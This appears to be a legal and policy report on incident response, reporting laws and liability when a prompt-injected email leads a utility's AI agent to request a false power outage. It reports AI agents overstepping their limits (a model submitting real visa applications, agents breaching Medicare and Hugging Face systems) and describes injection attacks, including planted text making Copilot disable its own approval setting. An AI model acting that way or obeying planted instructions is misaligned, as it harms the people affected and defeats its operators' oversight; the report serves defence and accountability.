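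Staff should disable the account but not delete it, since deletion may also remove records. Before starting any cleanup, they should copy the email, the agent's stored memory and the logs. The builder should ask the model developer to preserve its own records the same day, because developers often delete prompts after about 30 days. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Once that rule applies, a builder that releases a new model before informing them could breach it.

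Some actions, such as drafting a work order, are easy to reverse. If the power is already off, a crew may be working on the line and restoring the supply remotely could kill someone, so a control engineer has to confirm that the line is clear first. If the agent has emailed network records to a stranger, no one can retrieve them.

The distributor also has to look for other victims. Searching mailboxes for the same wording will miss a reworded attack, so it is better to also review every outage request since the agent began work that has no matching job, along with any job notes the agent wrote. The builder should run the same checks for its other customers, who may have received similar emails.

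Nobody has settled how the companies should divide this work. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), an industry framework, covers the responsibilities of providers and consumers. But NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about the May workshop, still lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. For now, the distributor has to rely on its contract.

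### The reporting deadlines

Most of these deadlines run from when the reporting company becomes aware of the incident, which may be long after the attack.

| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Does an injection without a break-in count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, Article 23 | Organisation in a listed sector | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Early warning in 24 hours; notification in 72 hours; final report a month after the notification | Very likely, if serious enough |
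| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Yes, if it leads to one of these harms |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer | An actively exploited vulnerability, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | Early warning in 24 hours; notification in 72 hours; final report later | Probably |
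| GDPR, Article 33 | Controller; a processor must alert the controller | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours; without undue delay for the processor | Yes, if it affects personal data |
| DORA, Article 19 | Financial firm | A major technology incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of awareness; further reports later | Yes, if it meets the thresholds |
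| CIRCIA (rule pending) | Critical infrastructure company within the final rule's scope | A substantial cyber incident; a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours after a payment | Probably, under the 2024 draft |

If a planner discovers the false request at 10 a.m. on Tuesday and the incident is significant, the distributor's early warning is due by 10 a.m. on Wednesday and its fuller notification by 10 a.m. on Friday. If the agent also leaked customers' details, the GDPR report is also due on Friday. The builder's deadlines under the Cyber Resilience Act run from when the builder learns of the attack.

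The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026 and covers products already on the market. Article 73 of the AI Act will have no practical effect on critical infrastructure until the Act's high-risk rules apply to it on 2 December 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline from 72 to 96 hours and limiting it to high-risk breaches. Companies should plan for 72 hours unless they have confirmed that the change is in force. British operators of essential services also have 72 hours under the 2018 Regulations, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add an initial notice within 24 hours.

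Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but companies don't have to report under it until a detailed rule takes effect. In July, SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) described missed deadlines and a September forecast that has since proved wrong. CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026), which describes the rule's scope as still open. The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* presents the White House review as companies' last chance to influence the text. The review was still under way on 10 November, when Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported that CISA had added more detail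 about attackers' techniques to its form. American utilities can use the form voluntarily in the meantime.

### Whether an injection counts when nobody broke in

An incident can fall under these laws without a stolen password or a hacked server. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. A false outage request is inauthentic data in the planning software, and the outage would interrupt a service. Whether the incident is "significant" is harder to decide. An outage affecting three homes might not qualify by customer count, but it could if one customer depends on a ventilator. NIS2 also covers incidents capable of causing such damage, so finding the request before Thursday doesn't necessarily remove the duty to report.

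GDPR is simpler because a breach can be accidental. An employee or an agent may cause one by emailing a medical file to the wrong person. But if the power goes off and no personal data leaks, GDPR will usually be irrelevant.

The duty to report under Article 73 depends on the harm, so the cause matters less, but many injections that do less harm can go unreported. Engineers can normally restore power within hours, so a false outage would be serious but arguably not "irreversible". If someone died because of it, the builder would clearly have to report. Distributors probably won't learn of many injections through this article.

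The Cyber Resilience Act's definition of a vulnerability includes a "susceptibility" that an attacker can exploit. It is more useful to treat each path from untrusted text to a harmful action as a separate vulnerability than to read the definition literally, which could make every successful injection an exploitation of the same permanent weakness in the model. If each path counts separately, the builder would report that outside email could reach the outage tool, and the authorities and other customers would know what to look for.

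CISA's 2024 draft of the CIRCIA rule covers incidents that seriously affect the safety of operational systems or disrupt a company's ability to deliver services. The agent's authority to make a request is a weak reason to exclude an injection from the rule, because the attacker had no such authority. The incident definition in a CISA exercise that year, which SecurityWeek reproduced, also covers harm to systems connected to the AI, provided the incident disrupts the AI system's behaviour and requires intervention.

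### The White House demand of October 2026

AI companies largely decide how, when and what to report after their models misbehave, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). The White House tried to change this after Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one of these actions, in which a model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August, but the department processed none of them.

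On 9 October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models immediately and repair any harm. It warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The Force called this a national security obligation, but its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Without a statute behind it, the demand is better understood as political pressure than as a legal duty like those in the table. It also targets AI companies, so the distributor would have no obvious role.

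The Force later put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. It has also urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Companies will report more if reporting doesn't expose them to fines, but a broad promise to limit liability could protect careless ones. NIS2's rule is better because notifying cannot itself increase a company's liability, but the company is still responsible for poor security.

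On 16 October, three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary advice for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Its ten practices range from technical controls to notifying the government. It mainly addresses "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed. A footnote treats actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, so an injection cannot be the primary cause of a control incident.

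The distinction makes sense because an agent that misbehaves on its own needs a different remedy from one that followed an attacker's instructions. But on Tuesday morning the distributor doesn't yet know which of these happened. If a reporting scheme excluded injections, a company would have a reason to blame an attacker whenever the evidence was unclear. Michael's process should therefore accept reports of any significant action the operator didn't want, and leave the cause to be determined later.

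Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece for TechRadar, that NIST's playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies recommend coordinating with affected parties and creating a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But because these practices are voluntary, they give victims no right to be notified promptly.

### A breach that took three months to reach the victim

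In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". An injected agent could reach another organisation's systems in the same way, although this breach was not a prompt injection.

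A reporting deadline that starts when the victim learns of an incident gives little protection before then. If the portal had belonged to a European hospital, the hospital's 24-hour reporting deadline under NIS2 might not have started until September, and for three months nobody there would have known to check which records the agent had opened. The distributor's contract should therefore require the builder to report a suspected incident within, say, 12 hours, without waiting to confirm the cause. The builder needs the same promise from the model developer.

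Laws aimed at developers can also set the threshold for mandatory reporting too high. California officials said the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but GovAI points out that EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

### When a flaw gets a public number

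EchoLeak has a number in the CVE programme, which assigns public numbers to known software flaws. Microsoft announced in 2024 that it would publish CVE numbers for critical cloud flaws even if customers had nothing to install. Publishing these numbers helps operators check whether a flaw affected them in the past.

Many large suppliers assign the CVE numbers for their own products, so whether an injection flaw gets one depends partly on whether the supplier considers it a flaw. In 2025 the security company FireTail reported that invisible characters could carry instructions to Google's Gemini. According to FireTail, Google regarded this as social engineering and declined to treat it as a security bug. The CVE programme's rules don't let a supplier refuse a number merely because a product uses AI, but they leave room to dispute whether the behaviour is a vulnerability.

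A CVE number works best when it covers a specific path in a specific product. CVE-2025-53773, for example, covers a flaw in GitHub Copilot. The researcher Johann Rehberger showed that planted text could make Copilot turn off human approval in its own settings and then run commands on the programmer's computer. Microsoft could close that path without making the model immune to injection. A single number for "language models follow planted instructions" would apply to almost every product and would not help anyone decide what to repair.

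The same approach shows who should make the repair. The builder has to fix a product that lets an agent change its own permissions, and a tool supplier has to fix a tool that accepts forged requests. If the operator granted an unnecessary permission, the operator has to withdraw it, and the problem is unlikely to get a CVE number. The model developer should make the model less susceptible to injection, but its customers can't wait until it is immune. From December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will also require manufacturers to report any vulnerability they find in a component to whoever makes or maintains that component.

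### What "fixed" means before the agent restarts

When a supplier announces a fix, it could mean that a filter now catches the original email, that further training has made the model more resistant, or that software now blocks the harmful action. Only the third lets the distributor say that this attack path is closed. The Cyber Resilience Act accepts mitigation as well as a full fix, since the final report on an exploited vulnerability is due 14 days after a "corrective or mitigating measure" becomes available.

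The distributor should ask the builder to state which kind of fix it has made and what an injection could still do. The notice might read: "The agent's account can no longer request outages. The model may still follow instructions hidden in an email, and could misfile a report."

Testers should then send the original email and many reworded versions to a copy of the agent, and try the blocked action directly from its account. They also need to remove the planted text from the agent's memory and the job notes, or its first search could restart the attack. The agent gets new credentials, with fewer permissions if possible. For the first two weeks it could draft work orders while staff send every reply themselves. Someone who didn't build the fix should approve the restart, and refuse if nobody can explain how Monday's email led to Thursday's outage.

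## Who is liable when an injected prompt causes harm

Suppose nobody notices Monday's false request, and the power goes off on Thursday morning. The battery on a man's home ventilator runs down before anyone reaches him, and he suffers brain damage. A cold store on the same street loses €400,000 worth of frozen fish.

The person who sent the email is liable to both victims. But the sender may have used a stolen mailbox and may live in a country that won't cooperate with the police. If the sender works for a foreign government, state immunity may block the claim. Even a convicted attacker will seldom have enough money for a lifetime of nursing care. The victims will therefore look for a company that made the attack possible and can pay.

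| Claim | Against whom | What the victim must prove | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate wrong | Attacker | The attacker meant to cause harm | Nobody finds the attacker, or the attacker has no money |
| Negligence | Distributor, builder or model developer | Carelessness that caused foreseeable harm | The company took reasonable care, or only its own logs show otherwise |
| EU product liability | Builder, perhaps the model developer | A defect that caused injury or damaged personal property | The victim is a business, or the product is too old |
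| US product liability | The same | Usually a defect in design or a missing warning | The court decides that the agent is not a product |
| US hacking law | Attacker | Intent or knowledge | The companies had neither |

### Duty and breach in negligence

In a negligence claim, the victim must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty and that the breach caused the harm. *AB 316*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a recent AI bill, cites the state's broad rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The distributor would find it hard to deny a duty to a customer on its own register of medical equipment. The builder probably owes a duty too, because it supplied the outage tool. The model developer has a better defence, since it may not know that the distributor exists.

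Other states protect utilities more. After New York's 1977 blackout, a tenant fell on a dark staircase and sued the electricity company Con Edison. The state's highest court rejected his claim in 1985 because his landlord, not he, was Con Edison's customer for the staircase lighting, and the judges feared liability to millions of people.

Breach is harder to judge because no amount of care makes a language model immune to injection. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to outsiders. Negligence is often adequate, because the victim can base the claim on a decision that the company could have made differently. For example, the company may well have been careless to give the model the outage tool while it reads strangers' email, even though using a language model is not careless in itself.

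In 1947 Learned Hand, the American judge who had also decided *The T.J. Hooper*, expressed the test as a formula. A company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Removing the outage tool would take up about 80 hours of the distributor's planners' time a year, which at €50 an hour makes B €4,000. If a false outage would cause €2 million of harm, keeping the tool is careless whenever the yearly chance of such an outage exceeds 0.2%. The distributor could hardly show that the chance was lower, because even if none of 300 test emails succeeded, the success rate could still be 1% per email.

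The same formula can also clear a company of negligence. Suppose the redesigned agent saves the distributor €150,000 a year and leaves a one in 10,000 yearly chance of a €2 million loss. The expected loss is €200 a year, so the distributor isn't careless if it keeps using the agent. If the loss happens anyway, the man on the ventilator has no negligence claim, although his injury is just as bad. Courts seldom have reliable numbers like these, but they also weigh the savings against the likelihood and size of the loss.

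A negligence claim against the model developer would need a more specific failure, such as publishing misleading test results or ignoring a training method that competitors used successfully. A claim that the developer should have made its model immune to prompt injection would be much harder to win.

### Whether the attacker's act breaks the chain

All three companies will say that the attacker caused the outage. Courts used to be more willing to accept this argument when the third party had committed a crime. But under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential American summary of case law, a crime doesn't relieve the defendant of liability if the risk of that crime was part of what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a hotel that leaves its guests' keys on an unattended desk can still be liable when a burglar uses them.

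Keeping the outage tool away from outside email is a precaution against exactly this kind of attack, a malicious email. The NCSC warned about prompt injection in December 2025, and ASD's ACSC and its partners did so in May 2026, so a company that runs a power network can hardly call prompt injection unforeseeable. It can still argue that nobody could have predicted this particular email. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a proposal to judge foreseeability more generally, so that foreseeing this kind of failure is enough. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty, but objects that it doesn't help a court divide the blame between several companies.

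The builder may have a better defence in arguing that the agent made no difference. If a human planner would have believed the same email and ordered the same outage, removing the agent would not have saved the patient. The builder would need evidence of how planners treat forged emails, and the victim could answer that a competent planner would have phoned the contractor to check.

Victims may also struggle to prove fault because the companies hold nearly all the evidence. Lior tells Axios that courts need not always "pierce the black box". If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from the event itself. An outage that nobody ordered is also suspicious, although a tired employee or an ordinary software error could have caused it. When several companies' agents work together, the victim may not know whom to sue. Srinivasan suggests presuming that the developer of the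 coordinating agent bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise. That would give the victim a company to sue, but it could be unfair to that developer if another supplier's agent introduced the malicious text.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

EU product liability doesn't require the victim to prove carelessness. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 directive and covers products first put on sale or into use after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software without a physical carrier.

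The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. The distributor's original agent may be too old for the new rules. But if the builder substantially modifies it through an update, the modified agent counts as a new product from that moment. Replacing the model could count as a substantial modification if it created a new hazard that the builder had not foreseen in its risk assessment.

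The builder is the agent's manufacturer. The model is a component, so its developer can be liable as well if a defect in the model made the agent defective. The distributor isn't liable under the directive merely for using the agent, but it becomes a manufacturer if it develops an agent for its own use. It could also become one if it connects an outage tool to a product that the builder sold for drafting letters. If the builder is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the builder's authorised representative.

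A product liability claim by the patient against the distributor for the outage itself would probably fail. Electricity is a product too, and in 2014 Germany's highest civil court held a network operator liable for an excessive voltage that damaged a customer's appliances. But in an outage, the company has supplied no electricity that could be defective.

### When the agent is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's foreseeable use, the effect of connected products and safety-related cybersecurity requirements. The public can reasonably expect that a stranger's email will not cut off a ventilator, even though it cannot reasonably expect a model to resist every planted instruction. The original agent is therefore probably defective as a whole, even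 if its model is as good as any other.

The builder cannot avoid liability by warning customers about injection, because under the recitals a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. An outsider's attack does not reduce the builder's liability to the victim either, and the recitals give the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. Whether the attacker broke the chain of causation matters far less here than in a negligence trial, where it could take up much of the time. The same rule covers the distributor's staff, so the builder must pay the patient in full even if a planner should have noticed the request. The builder can then try to recover part of the money from the distributor under national law.

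Manufacturers also have a state-of-the-art defence, which frees them from liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The defence does not cover a defect that could be discovered, even if nobody could repair it. Specialists have described prompt injection since 2022, so the defence offers almost no protection for a product sold in 2026. It might still protect a manufacturer when the attack is of a completely new kind, unless the member state has removed the defence.

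The model developer has a more promising defence, because a component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect comes from the design of the finished product. The developer would argue that the builder created the danger by giving the same agent access to outside email and the outage tool. This defence should succeed unless the model was much easier to manipulate than the builder had good reason to believe. If the builder uses an open-weight model that was released outside any commercial activity, the builder, not the developer, is liable for defects in the model.

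### Evidence and presumptions

Under the directive, the victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once the victim presents a plausible claim, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The court must also presume that the product was defective if the victim shows that it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. Under the recitals, this includes failing to equip a product with legally required logging. A defendant could therefore lose a case because its agent lacked the required logging. This will matter more from December 2027, when the AI Act's requirements for critical infrastructure begin to apply.

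If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. According to the recitals, a victim need not explain how an AI system works to benefit from this rule. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, and a builder with a complete record of Monday's email could do so much more easily than one without.

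These rules make it easier for the patient to sue, and the companies cannot use a contract to limit what they owe him. Liability caps in their agreements affect only how they split the compensation between themselves. He has three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market.

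### The losses that the directive leaves out

Only natural persons, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, the destruction of personal data files and damage to property, except property used exclusively for professional purposes. The cold store therefore cannot claim for its losses under the directive, but a family across the street can claim for the food in its freezer.

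Leaks of personal data are also excluded. If the agent had emailed the patient's medical details to a stranger, he would rely instead on Article 82 of the GDPR, which entitles people to compensation for damage caused by breaches of the regulation. The Court of Justice held in the Bulgarian tax agency case that a controller cannot avoid liability merely because hackers caused the damage. It also held that a person can be compensated for fear of future misuse if they prove it.

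A business that loses stock or money has to claim under national law and normally has to prove fault. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made such claims easier by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

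Several members of the European Parliament want new legislation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute names Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and Kim van Sparrentak among those who say recent incidents have exposed gaps. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, considers the AI Act sufficient for autonomous agents. The act may prevent some attacks and lets authorities fine companies, but the fines don't cover the loss of the cold store's fish.

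### The unsettled position in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts developed it for physical goods. The law firm FKKS expects claims that an agent was defectively designed because it lacked safeguards or did not require human approval for high-stakes actions. A court would ask whether a safer design was feasible. A safer design was plainly feasible for the distributor's agent, since the redesigned version does most of the same work. Victims may also claim that the seller failed to warn its customers about security risks.

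California is one of the better states for a victim to bring a product liability claim, if the court accepts that the agent is a product. The victim can win by showing that the product's design caused the injury, unless the manufacturer proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The victim doesn't need to have bought the product. But many companies sell their software as a service, and courts have not settled how far product liability applies to such services.

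Agency law, which governs when one party's acts bind another, matters more if the attack produces a contract. Suppose an injected prompt makes a distributor's purchasing agent order €50,000 of transformers from an honest supplier. The supplier may argue that the order is binding because the distributor presented the agent as its buyer, which FKKS describes as apparent authority. The supplier's case is much weaker if the order was so strange that a reasonable seller would have checked it.

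### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California's Civil Code section 1714.46 (enacted as AB 316) has barred defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The bar applies to the model developer, the builder and the distributor.

AB 316 makes little difference to most injection cases because the companies can still blame the attacker, which is the more natural defense. The law lets them present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity", so they can also blame one another. It is more useful when an agent causes harm with no attacker, or when the logs don't show whether there was one.

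Under California's rules on shared fault, a defendant can save a lot of money by blaming the attacker. A measure that voters approved in 1986 makes each defendant pay only its own share of damages for pain and suffering, although any one of them may have to pay all the financial losses. In a 1991 case about an assault at a bar, a state appeals court let the jury assign 75% of the fault to the attacker and 20% to the bar. A jury could also assign fault to an unknown person who sends a malicious email.

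### Why hacking law rarely reaches the companies

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), generally requires intent or knowledge. It therefore suits the attacker, who deliberately sent a harmful instruction, but fits the distributor and its suppliers badly, because none of them wanted the outage. Victims can sue violators under the statute, but it expressly bars such suits for negligent software design.

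The problem is worse when an agent hacks a system on its own, because there may be no guilty person. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that an agent could do something for which a person would be prosecuted, yet "no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc). An injection normally has a guilty person, so the missing intent is less of a problem for prosecutors than for victims who need someone solvent to sue.

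### What courts have decided

No court appears to have ruled on who must pay for harm caused by a prompt injection. The closest decisions involve agents and chatbots that nobody had attacked, so they are relevant to some of the arguments but don't address how an attacker's involvement affects liability.

A Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible when its chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. FKKS notes that the tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers. That court would be unlikely to excuse a builder who told the patient that everyone knows models make mistakes.

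Perplexity's shopping agent logged into people's Amazon accounts at their request. In March 2026, in a case between Amazon and Perplexity, a federal court in California temporarily blocked the agent, reasoning that the users had given permission but Amazon had not. The case is now before an appeals court. If the appeals court accepts this reasoning, a company whose hijacked agent enters someone else's system may not be able to argue that a customer's password gave it permission, though it could still argue that it did not intend the access.

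The break-in at Hugging Face could also reach the courts. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about it, and describes this as a sign of possible scrutiny under consumer protection, privacy or computer crime laws. A state could argue that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Since no attacker was involved, a judge wouldn't need to decide whether an attacker's actions break the chain of causation, but a ruling could still help later victims by explaining what safeguards a developer should have had.

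### The patient and the cold store

To see how much the law matters, suppose the same outage happens in Germany and in California. In both cases, the builder sold the agent after 9 December 2026, and a court finds the builder and the distributor careless.

In Germany, the patient can recover full compensation from the builder under the EU directive without proving that the builder was careless. He can also sue the distributor for negligence under German law. The attacker's role doesn't reduce what the builder owes the patient. If the patient or his carer had negligently ignored a warning to charge the battery, the court could reduce the award.

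The cold store has to prove negligence. German courts have treated this kind of loss as damage to property since at least 1964, when the highest civil court held a company liable for eggs that spoiled in an incubator after the company cut a power cable. But a German regulation caps a network operator's liability for damage to a low-voltage customer's property at €5,000 unless the operator was at least grossly negligent. If the distributor was negligent but not grossly so, the cold store has to seek the other €395,000 from the builder.

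In California, suppose the patient has $1 million of medical bills and lost income, and the jury awards another $2 million for pain and suffering. It assigns 60% of the fault to the attacker, 25% to the distributor and 15% to the builder. He can collect the whole $1 million from either company. For pain and suffering, he gets $500,000 from the distributor and $300,000 from the builder. The attacker owes the remaining $1.2 million and will probably never pay it, so the patient receives $1.8 million of his $3 million.

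The cold store does better there than under the EU directive. Its ruined stock, worth say $400,000, is a financial loss, so a court can order either company to pay all of it. If the jury finds the cold store 20% at fault for having no backup generator, the award falls to $320,000. The distributor may rely on the terms of service that its regulator approved, but in 1953 California's Supreme Court held that such terms did not excuse an electricity company that had carelessly failed to warn a fish hatchery about a power cut.

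| Victim | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Full compensation from the builder without proof of carelessness; negligence claim against the distributor | $1.8 million of $3 million, because the attacker's share of pain and suffering goes unpaid |
| Cold store | Nothing under the directive; up to €5,000 from an ordinarily careless distributor and the rest from a careless builder | $320,000 of $400,000 from either company, after a deduction for having no generator |

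Both victims would have trouble collecting compensation if the builder is a small company with no insurance. The patient in Germany could then pursue the model developer, but the developer would probably argue that the builder's design caused the defect. His claim against the distributor would be worth more in practice.

### American proposals

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best when "creators are liable for what they build and generate". Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that this approach sets up conflicts over who pays. "Creators" could also mean either the developer of the model or the builder of the product. If neither was careless, existing law may leave an injured patient without compensation.

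Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, sets out the bill's terms. An operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as introduced, but *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse), written a day later, reports only plans to introduce it.

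Even if the bill passed, the patient might not be able to use it, because it is aimed at agents that break into computers. The distributor's agent used its own account to make an authorized request, so the companies would argue that it never hacked anything. Support for the bill is also uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's call for regulation puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party.

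Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act goes further. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) explains that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. That would help people whose injuries go uncompensated under the Hand formula. In an injection case, a developer's liability would depend largely on whether the final text let it blame the attacker or the company that chose the tools.

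An older bipartisan bill, the *AI LEAD Act*, would clarify product liability. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, victims or attorneys general could bring claims for defective design and failure to warn. The bill's text, which the committee also published, has separate provisions for developers and deployers and another on unconscionable limits on liability. Treating developers and deployers separately suits prompt injection because a single rule for both would not account for who chose the permissions.

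Some states could also lose rules they already have. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want a federal duty of care for AI firms and that their draft would override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the bill could override AB 316. Victims would gain from a national duty of care only if they could sue to enforce it.

Academic proposals focus on how to divide blame. Yao would use the log of an interaction to find where the agent departed from what its user had authorised. In one example, a man asked an agent to arrange meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao treats the search for meetings as authorised, but not the payment. The developer's duty of care would depend on a "Reasonable Agent" standard, under which an agent checks its limits, is open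 about uncertainty, confirms important steps and keeps records.

This approach can identify when the distributor's agent went wrong, which was just after it read the email. But the agent also had the distributor's standing permission to request outages, so asking what the user authorised doesn't settle who should have prevented the request. A court would still have to ask who gave the agent access to both the email and the tool for requesting outages. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a think-tank report on AI agents, calls for more research on combining several approaches to liability, which is sensible because none of these proposals covers the whole problem.

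### Fault or strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care. In 1980 the economist Steven Shavell explained that either strict liability or negligence can lead a company to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. But under negligence, a careful company doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so it may use a dangerous technology more than it should.

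The redesigned agent's expected harm is €200 a year, which the patient bears under negligence and the companies bear under strict liability. The distributor would keep the agent in both cases, because it saves €150,000. If an agent were riskier and had small benefits, strict liability might lead the company not to use it. This incentive is useful because nobody can remove the flaw, so the remaining decision is often whether to use a model at all.

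The main argument against strict liability is that the law doesn't treat human mistakes this way. If a clerk takes every reasonable precaution and still acts on a forged email, the distributor normally isn't liable for negligence. Making it pay because a model acted on the same email could discourage the use of a tool that makes fewer mistakes than the clerk. Calo similarly expects that courts will not impose strict liability on AI they regard as socially useful. Strict liability could also bankrupt small builders, and it would not compensate anyone if the builder had no money.

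These are good reasons against strict liability for every wrong answer or lost sale, but they are much weaker when an agent can cause death or serious injury. The patient cannot inspect the agent, refuse to use it or negotiate a lower price in return for the risk, whereas the company that connects a model to a dangerous action can. The company can also insure itself, spread the cost over many customers or leave the tool disconnected.

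At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, proposed strict liability for serious physical injury or death linked to AI-related cyber incidents. According to LaCasse, he would apply it to both developers and deployers. Limiting strict liability to severe harm is right, but a model developer should have a defence when it had no control over the tools, like the one for component makers in the EU directive. Otherwise it would have to insure against harm from reckless permissions that it never knew about. Negligence liability is enough for losses like the cold store's fish, because a business can install a generator and buy insurance against power cuts.

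### Whether insurance will pay

A liability rule helps the patient only if the liable company can pay, which for a small builder usually means having insurance. The distributor's existing policies may not cover a patient injured when an email cuts off a ventilator. Cyber policies typically pay for data recovery, investigations and claims over leaked information, but often exclude physical injury. General liability policies cover injuries, but many exclude losses from computer incidents.

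Insurers have also begun to exclude AI-related claims. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for injury and damage arising from generative AI that insurers can add to general liability policies. A builder may therefore lose this cover at renewal without changing its product. Some insurers have drafted much broader exclusions that apply to almost any use of AI. The distributor's agent uses a language model to generate text and tool calls, so either kind of exclusion could apply to the patient's claim.

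Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition added wording to its policies to include security failures involving AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began to offer a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. If tests before the sale had shown that 1% of attacks succeed, the insurers could refuse to pay for the harm from Monday's email by arguing that it was one of the expected failures.

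Insurance could improve security if premiums depended on what an agent is allowed to do. An insurer might charge far less, for example, if the planning software rejects all outage requests from the agent's account. But insurers have few past claims to estimate the risk from. Because customers of the same developer share a model, one attack could also work against all of them, and insurers can absorb one large claim more easily than thousands on the same day. These are reasons to expect low limits and broad exclusions for some time.

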